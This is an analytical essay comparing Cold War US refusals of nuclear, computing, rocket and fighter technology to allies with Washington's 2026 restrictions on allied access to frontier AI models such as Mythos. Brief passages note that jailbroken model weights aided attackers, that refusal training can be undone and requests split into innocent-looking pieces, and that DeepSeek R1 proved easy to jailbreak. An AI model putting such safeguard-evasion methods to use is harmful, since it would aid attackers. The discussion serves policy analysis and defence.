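Historians agree about India, but one case does not show whether such aid usually makes weapons more likely. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) tested this by comparing countries over time, using the same set of more than 2,000 agreements. Countries with more civilian agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially when they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. His later book, *Atomic Assistance*, added case studies. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, these included American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet aid to Libya.

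Four scholars, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, responded to the article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Matthew Kroenig's own research points to a narrower cause, namely help with sensitive steps such as enrichment, plutonium separation and bomb design. Other critics doubt that foreign help matters so much. R. Scott Kemp, for example, argued in 2014 that several countries had built enrichment centrifuges largely by themselves. Selection is also a problem, because a government that wants a bomb, or thinks it might one day, has good reason to sign civilian agreements. Statistical controls for wealth and security threats reduce that problem but don't remove it.

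*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries running or building reactors for electricity were not significantly more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepted that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier, but argued that political effects offset this, because the programme attracts foreign spies and inspectors and gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

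The disagreement can be put in one inequality. Let B be the value that a government places on having the bomb, C the cost of building one from scratch, and P the punishment it expects. It starts a weapons programme if B > C + P. Civilian aid lowers the cost by some saving s, but it may also raise the expected punishment to P′. The aid therefore makes a weapons programme more attractive only if

s > P′ − P.

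Fuhrmann's results suggest that the saving is usually the larger side of the inequality, while Miller's suggest that the two sides roughly cancel out for power programmes. Both could be right, because Fuhrmann's agreements include research reactors and training, while Miller looked at power programmes, which are large, visible and dependent on foreign fuel. India's case fits the inequality well, since CIRUS gave it a large saving and nobody had the right to inspect. Miller's result is also weaker than it may sound, because only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and with so few cases a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

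### Reactors, bombs and general models

Some people who want a government to lead on AI cite this history as a model. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to share AI's peaceful benefits borrowed from Atoms for Peace, as did a later proposal called "Chips for Peace". Others see the history as a warning. In 2021, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about powerful AI and concluded that radical schemes for international control can win wide support, but that the support may be weak and cynical. In a 2025 essay, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn rejected the nuclear framework altogether, arguing that rules designed around a weapon are a poor match for a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses.

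The most important difference is whether a state can separate what is useful from what is dangerous. A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb. To make a bomb from a reactor's plutonium, a country also needs a plant to separate the plutonium, a bomb design and people who can build it. Washington could therefore hand out reactors while keeping its bomb designs. It could also control the amount of uranium it supplied, because inspectors can weigh uranium and the 1946 law could cap each loan below a bomb's worth.

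A general AI model has no such divisions. The same weights that help a programmer repair software can help an attacker break into it, as the Amazon jailbreak of Fable showed. Refusal training does not separate the two uses, because people with the weights can often undo it. Officials also cannot set a safe quantity, because a user can split a harmful project into many small, innocent-looking questions.

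Developers may be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model during training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models were otherwise about as capable, and 10,000 steps of further training failed to teach them the missing knowledge. But they could still use such information when a request included it. The method suits knowledge found in identifiable documents. It would probably work much less well for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

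The two cases also differ in what people want. Utilities wanted electricity, and no company asked Congress for nuclear weapons. Security firms want Mythos for its dangerous ability, so a version without that ability would be of little use to them.

Hosted access narrows the difference, and the AEC did something similar with uranium. The 1964 law let it enrich uranium for American and foreign customers from 1969, so they got fuel without learning how to build the plants. Hosted access can provide two protections that CIRUS lacked. It reduces the saving s in the inequality, because a user who loses the account cannot run the model, and it can raise the expected punishment, because the owner is more likely to notice misuse.

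The protection depends on the owner's ability to recognise misuse. The owner cannot take back an answer that helped an attacker, just as Canada could not take back the plutonium. Rivals can still distill the model. The arrangement also lasts only while customers accept their dependence. By 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to enrich uranium together, through what became Urenco, and in 1974 the AEC stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took Urenco's centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them to enrich the uranium for its first bombs.

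## Allies refused American strategic technology: the bomb, computers, rockets and fighters

While the United States was helping its allies build reactors, it refused them other technology they wanted at least as much. Britain wanted a share in the bomb, France wanted large computers, France and West Germany wanted a rocket to launch their satellites, and Japan wanted the F-22 fighter. Washington turned down each request or attached conditions. How long a refusal lasted seems to have depended more on what the ally could do in response than on how firmly officials stated it.

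### Britain and the bomb

During the war Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the bomb, and in 1944 they agreed to continue after Japan's defeat. Most members of Congress did not know of these secret agreements when they passed the 1946 Act that ended the exchange. Congress feared leaks and had just learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

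British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb anyway. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had told colleagues that Britain needed one with a Union Jack on top. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that the previous government had spent close to £100 million on it without telling Parliament what the money was for. Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after the decision. The wartime American project took about three years but had far more money and people, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the American refusal caused.

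The United States did offer Britain partial substitutes. Early in 1948 it released some technical information, and in return Britain gave up its wartime right to consent before the United States used the bomb. In 1949 American negotiators proposed making most of the weapons in the United States and giving Britain a share. Those talks collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Britain's atomic research centre who had spied for the Soviet Union.

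*The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) dates Britain's first thermonuclear test to 15 May 1957. The explosion was much weaker than planned, and Britain did not exceed a megaton until November. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and President Eisenhower wanted allied scientists working with American ones. In July 1958 Congress changed the law so that the government could share weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own weapons. Only Britain qualified. The condition limited the spread of the bomb, but it also rewarded Britain for developing its own weapons after the United States had refused to help.

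The refusal had lasted twelve years. Britain soon adopted an American warhead design, and in 1962 it agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines. Today it draws its Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy. Washington regained a good deal of influence over the British force, but only by helping to arm it.

### Computers for France

Designing a hydrogen bomb takes a great deal of calculation, and in the 1960s the fastest computers came from two American companies, IBM and Control Data Corporation (CDC). Their main French customer was the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which did civilian research and also designed weapons. American officials worried that a French bomb could start an arms race in Western Europe or even trigger a nuclear war, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified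 documents. In April 1964 President Johnson's White House put the policy of refusing help into a directive, NSAM 294.

In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, written late that year, Dean Rusk took it to mean that the United States should deny France anything that would significantly help it acquire an independent nuclear force, or that would mark the United States as a major supplier. It should take equal care not to deny France anything else. Rusk wanted to approve the 63 kilograms of enriched uranium that France had requested under a 1959 agreement, because refusing would cause the French "only minor technical inconvenience" but could do serious political damage. He saw no comparable political risk in blocking two computer sales, because they involved no agreement between governments.

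According to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013), Washington refused an export licence for a large computer to France in May 1965. The French government was already alarmed because the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's main computer maker, the year before. In 1966 President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a French computer industry. The refusal and the loss of Bull both helped the plan's promoters, and their effects are hard to separate. In October 1966 the French and American finance ministers, Michel Debré and Henry Fowler, agreed that the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, could buy American machines for its civilian side but not for its weapons division. The civilian side had a CDC 6600 by October 1967 and a large IBM the next year.

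The Plan Calcul did little to replace what Washington had refused. Its new company, CII, focused on medium-sized business computers, and Mounier-Kuhn calls its plans for a large computer very vague. The historical study *Plan Calcul* (2022) found that the government had hoped to avoid an industry dependent on the state, but ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. French users kept buying American computers. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States. In 1975 the government gave up on keeping CII independent and decided to merge it with a company in which the American firm Honeywell held a large stake.

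France tested a hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, while the embargo on its weapons division was still in force. Pierre Billaud, who ran the main design laboratory until 1966, recalled that his team already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch. Some colleagues blamed the team's software for the lack of progress, but Billaud thought the problem was that nobody on the team knew how to compress the fuel enough for it to burn well. He also blamed the Defence Ministry, which had refused for years to pay for hydrogen bomb research, and said a tip from a foreign source (by most accounts the British weapons scientist William Cook) sped up the final step. Billaud had his own record to defend, but computers were probably not what held France back. China, which could not buy American computers at all, took less than three years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb,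 while France took eight and a half.

The embargo became harder to defend in the 1970s. President Nixon had secretly begun helping France with its missiles in 1970, and the French weapons division now wanted a CDC 7600, a newer, faster computer. In 1974 officials advised IBM not to pursue a similar sale. The same year Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, told the French he would consider their request sympathetically, and the Pentagon raised no objection, so the French placed an order with CDC. IBM found out and protested. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (1975), Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that approving only CDC's sale was probably not feasible, because IBM was certain to hear of it. They preferred to approve one large computer and let the French choose the maker.

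Kissinger rejected that advice at first. In May 1976 he recommended that President Ford approve an exception and allow IBM to compete. He argued in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that a refusal might slow French weapons work somewhat but would not stop it, because the French could try combining several less advanced American computers they already had. Ford marked no decision on the memorandum.

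American officials also had trouble getting their own colleagues to follow the policy. In 1975 the Pentagon proposed exposing samples of French warhead materials to an underground nuclear test in Nevada without telling the French. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt agreed to the proposal, but warned that an "overenthusiastic" Pentagon employee could easily pass on the result, since the French needed only to hear that the materials had survived.

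### Symphonie and Ariane

Intelsat, a consortium the United States dominated, began in 1964 to run a single global system of communications satellites. In June 1967 two of its members, France and West Germany, agreed to build two satellites of their own, called Symphonie. They wanted to catch up with the United States in aerospace and win more of Intelsat's contracts, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). They first described the project as purely experimental, which they thought would qualify it for American technical help. Within months French officials made it known that they hoped it would lead to a working system.

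American officials objected mainly on economic grounds. Intelsat had to pay its own way, and a regional system that governments subsidised could take its traffic. In the spring of 1970 the two governments failed to obtain several satellite subsystems from American manufacturers and had to plan to develop them at home. The expected cost rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970, and the first launch slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. America was only partly responsible. The two countries had promised each other equal shares of the contracts, and CIA analysts blamed repeated delays on the reshuffling this required.

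France and Germany meant to launch Symphonie on Europa II, a rocket that several European countries were building together. The rocket failed on its only flight, in November 1971, and the project ended in 1973. That left NASA, which agreed to launch the satellites on condition that the two countries used them only for experiments, not commercially. The satellites went up in December 1974 and August 1975. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* describes this condition as a "catch" that drove European decisions about space for years. Airbus has some stake in this account, because its predecessor companies worked on the satellites.

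European ministers approved the Ariane rocket in July 1973, more than a year before the first Symphonie flew, so the American launch terms cannot fully explain the decision. France had long wanted a European launcher, and it agreed to pay more than 60% of the development cost of about 2 billion francs. But from October 1972 American policy had tied launches of competing communications satellites to Intelsat's rules, which gave Ariane's supporters a concrete example of Europe's dependence on the United States. Ariane first flew in December 1979, and by the late 1980s it carried about half of the world's commercial satellites. The United States could no longer use its control of launches to set conditions on what Europeans did with their satellites. Europe later also built Galileo, its own counterpart to GPS.

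The project also gave France and Germany some bargaining power before its first launch. By the end of 1970 Intelsat's members had accepted regional systems in principle, provided they were technically compatible with the global one and caused it no "significant economic harm". Companies outside the United States won none of the work on Intelsat's first generation of satellites, 3% on the second, 6% on the third and between 28% and 37% on the fourth. The CIA's analysts saw this as some evidence that the plan was working, though other West European countries and Japan had also pressed for the change in the rules.

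### Japan and the F-22

The F-22 is a stealth fighter, which enemy radar has difficulty detecting. In 1998 Congress began barring the government from spending money to approve its sale to any foreign country, under the Obey Amendment, named after Representative David Obey. Congress mainly wanted to keep the technology from leaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) also noted a fear that other countries would ask for the aircraft once Japan had it. Israel had reportedly expressed interest, and South Korea had suggested that it might seek the F-22 too.

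Japan wanted the aircraft because China was modernising its air force. Japan had no record of re-exporting American technology, but in 2002 Japanese military personnel had leaked secret data about Aegis, an American naval weapon system. Japan was also likely to want the same fighter the US Air Force flew and to build some of it under licence, whereas the Pentagon would presumably have offered a weaker version made in America.

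Congress kept the ban despite considerable pressure from American interests. Lockheed Martin estimated that it had 3,351 people working on the F-22, and suppliers may have employed as many as 25,000 more. Foreign orders would have kept the assembly line open and cut the cost of each aircraft. Senior Pentagon leaders hinted that they favoured exports, although the department was officially neutral. The House's defence spending bill for 2007 would have repealed the ban, but House opponents of exports worked with the Senate to keep it in the final law. In December 2009 Congress renewed the ban and let the Pentagon study a possible export version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (2009).

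By then the production line was closing. *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (Gertler, 2013) records that the Air Force stopped buying at 187 aircraft and that the plant in Georgia put its tools into storage. After that, a repeal would have helped Japan only if somebody paid to reopen the line.

In December 2011 Japan chose the F-35, a stealth fighter the United States had designed from the start for sale to allies. It was slower and less agile than the F-22, but its radar and electronics were more advanced. The first F-35s reached an operational base in Japan only in 2018, and Japan had to keep older fighters in service while it waited. Some 50,000 American troops in Japan and a treaty committing the United States to defend the country offset much of the risk.

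Japan has since moved away from relying on American fighters alone. It flew a small experimental stealth aircraft in 2016, and in 2022 it joined Britain and Italy to develop a fighter for the mid-2030s. Japan had other reasons, such as work for its own industry, but its officials had also learned from the F-22 that Congress could block sales of the best American aircraft indefinitely.

### When a refusal holds

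After a refusal an ally can build the technology, accept a substitute or go without. Let V be what it would gain from having the technology under its own control, S what the best available substitute is worth to it, K the cost of building, and R the harm it expects if building damages its relations with Washington. The ally builds if

V − S > K + R.

A refusal holds when K is out of the ally's reach, when S is nearly as large as V, or when R is large because the ally depends on American protection. Washington has the most influence over S, which it can raise by offering the ally something else.

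| Technology | Could the ally build it? | Substitute | Reliance on American protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb (Britain) | Yes, within six years | None that both sides accepted | Heavy | Refusal failed, and cooperation resumed after twelve years |
| Computers for weapons design (France) | Not the largest machines | Older American computers it already owned | Some, and unwelcome | Refusal held for about a decade but did not stop the hydrogen bomb |
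| Launches for commercial satellites (France and West Germany) | Not until 1979 | A NASA launch for experiments only | Heavy for West Germany, less for France | Both accepted the terms while Europe built its own rocket |
| F-22 (Japan) | Not soon | F-35 | Heavy | Refusal held |

Britain does not fit the condition about protection. It relied on American protection, and from 1948 it had American bombers on its soil, yet it kept building its own bomb, probably because the bomb was itself a form of protection. NATO did not exist in 1947, and ministers could not be sure that the United States would defend them in a crisis. Being refused the bomb gave them another reason for doubt, which raised V along with R. A Japanese government that wanted better fighters had no such reason to distrust the alliance, and a few squadrons could not have replaced American protection.

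Washington kept its largest computers out of the French weapons division for about ten years, but France still got its hydrogen bomb because the machines it already had were good enough. Officials who judged the embargo by whether anyone had broken it would have called it a success, even though it failed to achieve its purpose.

K also falls as an ally gains experience. In 1974 France and Germany could not launch a satellite of Symphonie's kind without NASA, but by 1980 they could. Of these arrangements, NASA's offer was the most like hosted access to an AI model, because the Americans kept the rocket and decided which uses to serve. It gave Washington complete control over the launch of two satellites, but it also gave Europeans a reason to build their own rocket, which ended that control.

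Building its own version did not always free an ally from American influence. Britain accepted American involvement again because American missiles were cheaper and better than any it could develop. Kissinger wanted to use help to gain similar influence over France, giving out "tid-bits" to "whet their appetites". He hoped this would make French policy friendlier and keep France and Britain competing with each other, which would hinder a united Europe. French officials said the early help had saved them time and money. In the mid-1990s the United States and France secretly signed a pact to share information on nuclear weapons technology, The Independent reported. France kept full command of its weapons throughout, so the United States could influence French decisions but no longer prevent them. It also had to hide the help it gave in the 1970s, partly because other allies might have asked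 for the same.

### Wider evidence

The best data on allies and refused technology concern the bomb. A 2014 statistical study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, covering 1945 to 2000, found that countries with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argued the same year that sanctions against weapons programmes look ineffective because the countries most exposed to American pressure seldom start one, so the sanctions researchers can observe fall mostly on countries that had little to lose. Both findings support the condition about protection, though Britain is an exception.

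Gene Gerzhoy's 2015 study of West Germany suggests why Britain differed. In the 1960s the United States threatened to withdraw its protection if West Germany sought the bomb, and West Germany gave way. South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plutonium-separation plant in January 1976 after similar pressure. The United States does not appear to have made such a threat to Britain. An ally's dependence makes a refusal effective only if the protector is willing to threaten to withdraw its protection, and such a threat can persuade other allies to depend on it less.

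None of this research shows how allies respond to refusals of civilian or general-purpose technology, for which the evidence is mostly single cases. The three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and the four cases here can cover at most half of them. In Japan's case all three conditions favoured a refusal that would hold, so nobody can tell which one decided the outcome. The ban on sales to Japan was also written into law, which made it harder to lift than a White House directive. Two of the four cases involve France under leaders unusually determined to be independent. Refusals that failed are probably over-represented, because historians write about those that led to a British bomb or a European rocket, while an ally that went without leaves little to study.

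These technologies also aged slowly, so British ministers could spend six years on a bomb and be confident that it would still be worth having. If an ally spent six years copying an AI model, the copy would be long out of date. To keep up, the ally would need to improve its models as fast as American developers do, which probably takes more money, chips and researchers than copying one model. That raises K for most allies. But the American lead would also be shorter, so an ally might only have to wait for open models to catch up.

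## Allies refused frontier AI in 2026

Washington kept American frontier models from allied governments in the spring, June and September of 2026. Each refusal lasted weeks or months, whereas Britain had waited twelve years for American help with nuclear weapons. Central banks and cyber agencies wanted to use the strongest model to find flaws in their own systems, while British government scientists wanted to test new models for dangers before release. After June, many governments also wanted assurance of supply, meaning confidence that nobody could switch off a model their hospitals and companies had come to use. Washington gave way most clearly on testing, the demand that required it to give up the least.

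### Europe asks for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and shared it with a few partners, almost all of them American companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also got access, but the euro area did not. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the launch partners, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

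In late April the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, publicly called on the EU to demand access to Mythos. It argued that European banks could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had the model unless they had it too. The European Central Bank began asking lenders how they were preparing for AI-powered attacks. On 4 May the euro area's finance ministers discussed Mythos in Brussels without reaching a result.

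Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to its list, but the White House blocked it. Officials thought that nobody could safely distribute a model able to write attack code, and that the secure facilities, access controls and monitoring needed for a larger group did not yet exist. The second concern had some basis, because unauthorised users had got into Mythos soon after its limited launch. But the National Security Agency was already using the model, and the US Treasury had asked for it. Officials may have trusted their own agencies' controls more than other people's, but that was awkward to tell governments that share intelligence with Washington.

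Unlike European authorities that wanted quick access, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, warned that giving banks the model immediately and broadly could threaten the financial system, because their security teams might be unable to handle everything it found.

Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May without result. White House opposition is the obvious reason, but Schaefer also quoted Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who thought Anthropic might be choosing the best outside testers and limiting the risk of leaks. Law called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI, which had a proven record. The Commission could not offer test results that Anthropic or Washington badly wanted. Its main legal tool, the AI Act, applies to foreign developers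 when they place a model on the European market, so it gives the Commission little power over a model that isn't sold there.

In May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with briefings from its engineers. This gave them the next best alternative within about a month of the White House blocking a competitor's model. If a government held the only frontier model, no competitor could offer a substitute, so its allies would have fewer alternatives and more reason to keep asking for access.

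By early June, Anthropic had given about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos, and the EU had reached an agreement for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to have access, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American laboratory. It is unclear whether the White House dropped its objection because of European pressure or for reasons of its own.

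### The June order and the request for an exemption

The order of 12 June ended the new arrangements within days. European governments, companies and research institutions, including ENISA and NATO, lost access without notice, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Accounts differ on whether ENISA had begun using the model. CEPS listed it among the recipients, while the German Marshall Fund mentioned only the agreement.

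Downing Street pressed the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sought one for British citizens and companies at the G7 summit in Evian, France, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). The conservative outlet was relaying a New York Post report in which an unnamed American official called an exemption "completely illogical" because the aim was to protect American technology.

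An exemption for all British citizens would have been hard to apply because Anthropic could not tell its customers' nationality. However, officials could have exempted a list of named British organisations, as they did for American companies and agencies about ten days later. The British request therefore failed more for policy reasons than practical ones.

The EU opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could no longer grant what Brussels wanted. President Trump met Amodei at the G7 summit and later said he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. When the department withdrew the order on 30 June, Europeans regained access to Fable on the same day as Americans. The promises the department obtained from Anthropic gave allies no rights, which suggests that allied complaints played at most a small part in the outcome.

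After the settlement, Anthropic and the administration went ahead with the wider partner list, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The European Commission was still asking for Mythos on 1 July, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States to plan regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier also said the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation", which suggests Brussels expected Washington to ask for changes to them in return.

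### Britain's testers lose access, and get it back

AISI had been in a stronger position than the EU because the main developers let it test new models before release under a voluntary agreement. Anthropic broke with that practice on 1 September, when it launched Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of a pre-release evaluation.

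In August, before Anthropic refused Britain access to its new model, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to new models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. Some British officials suspected that the American government was behind Anthropic's decision. Anthropic declined to comment, though it had said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible.

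On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A few weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which seems inconsistent with that policy unless American testers had already finished with the model.

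The timing embarrassed Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. He was in New York that week to present Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and to propose one set of global standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. For Mythos 5.1, it was at least 40 days counting from the model's launch. The interruption may have been longer, because Narayan did not list all the models, and the reported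 request had not concerned Google, the maker of the one he named. Ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the change. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles where ministers and technology executives talked. These accounts come largely from the side that wanted to claim a success. The American official had described the policy as a review before sharing, so the change may have come partly because the review ended. Still, this is the year's clearest case of Washington changing its position after an ally objected to an American refusal.

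Britain had testing expertise to trade. The American government's testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and evaluators in the United States use its open-source testing software, Inspect. If Washington cut off AISI's access, American companies would lose a capable outside tester, and the government would avoid only the risk of giving access to a small group of British specialists.

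The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri advised AISI to rely less on privileged access, help build up British firms that test AI, and research neglected problems such as verifying what AI agents have done.

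Burnham has since tried to make the institute harder to exclude. On 28 November he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Two days later he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a G20 agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. A Downing Street press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, offered AISI's help to other countries and independent evaluation to the companies. The more governments and developers use AISI's results, the more people would object if Washington cut it off again. However, the offers are new, and Trump had already rejected international guardrails.

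### Which requests succeeded

Canada and the United Arab Emirates are also relevant, though neither had a public dispute with Washington over a specific model. After the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to learn from it, build more and diversify, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process so that they could apply similar controls instead of having controls imposed on them. The Emirates have more to offer than most because an Emirati company, G42, is building a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI has agreed to use.

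| Ally | What it wanted | What it could offer | What it got | Did Washington change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, April to early June | Use of Mythos by banks and ENISA | A large market, but no established testing body | OpenAI's substitute, then an agreement for ENISA that the order interrupted | Possibly |
| EU, from mid-June | Use of Mythos again | Cooperation on chips and minerals | Fable with everyone else, and more talks about Mythos | No sign of it |
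| Britain, June | Exemption for its people and companies | A close alliance | A refusal, then Fable with everyone else | No |
| Britain, September and October | Testing before release | AISI's skills and results | Testing of the latest models | Yes |
| Canada | A more diverse supply | No specific offer reported | Fable with everyone else | It made no public request for an exemption |
| United Arab Emirates | A part in designing the controls | Data centres and money | No public commitment | No sign of it |

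The request that succeeded was the narrowest. It concerned a few specialists, and the White House could grant it by withdrawing an informal request to two companies, without changing a published rule. The British and European requests for use would have given a hacking tool to many organisations, each with its own staff and security. This difference may explain the outcome, but the evidence is thin because only one request succeeded. Britain also had better personal access to American officials in October than the EU seems to have had at any point in the year.

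A government holding its own model might therefore keep allies fairly quiet for a while by letting their experts test it. But testing would not protect a German bank, and the experts could then tell their governments exactly which capabilities they lacked.

### Sovereign AI: statements, money and contracts

European politicians answered the June order by calling for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run without another government's permission. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

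The money is less impressive than the statements, and much of it predates the order. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's main hope for a frontier model, was reportedly in talks in mid-June to raise $3.5 billion. The shutdown was only four days earlier, and talks on that scale usually take longer, so the order probably did not start them, though it may have helped. The sum is about 4% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share offering later in the year.

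The Commission had published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The Commission aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, and hopes to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within seven years. But it had not confirmed where the money would come from. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

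Canada's government had already promised, in December 2024, up to C$240 million towards computing power for Cohere, a Toronto AI company. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments had concluded they would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells AI to governments, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

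Contracts are better evidence of what buyers will do, and the clearest ones did not involve frontier models. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software, with the French firm ChapsVision. Tom's Hardware reported that France had cited the Anthropic shutdown. Germany's domestic intelligence service has also replaced Palantir, according to the German Marshall Fund. These agencies gave up software that a European company could match, while the EU kept asking for Mythos, which no European company could match.

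Companies kept their existing AI suppliers but prepared for losing access. Alex Stamos, who led the June open letter, told The Verge that American firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models, which no export order can turn off.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The German Marshall Fund cited reports that the most capable Chinese models can do most of what Fable does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos soon. CEPS put the gap between the best closed model and the best open one at 3.3% on a public leaderboard, and argued that European institutions had about six months before open models caught up with a new closed one. A general leaderboard is a poor guide to the rare hacking skills the banks wanted. But Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubted that closing a general gap of a few percentage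 points was worth an all-out race, a view that would suit a state withholding its model. She suggested smaller models and alliances with like-minded countries.

Chinese models have their own problems. CEPS noted that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had found DeepSeek's R1 model highly susceptible to jailbreaks, and a European agency may not want to use a Chinese model to examine its own defences, even on a machine it controls. Allied governments did not publicly embrace Chinese models. Even so, the models changed what Washington could achieve by refusing Fable, because they gave foreign companies a fallback that was good enough for most work and gave Chinese suppliers a sales argument.

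### Selling American AI abroad

While one part of the American government was restricting access, other parts were trying to increase sales. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 14320, to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreigners buy American goods, has its own programme for such sales, called ExportAI.

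In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was about to name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions". Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reported that the list included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that chosen companies could get faster export licences, help with their foreign operations and federal finance. People familiar with the plans expected Lutnick to announce the list within a week. Lutnick had issued an order against Anthropic in June, and his department was now preparing to help the company sell abroad.

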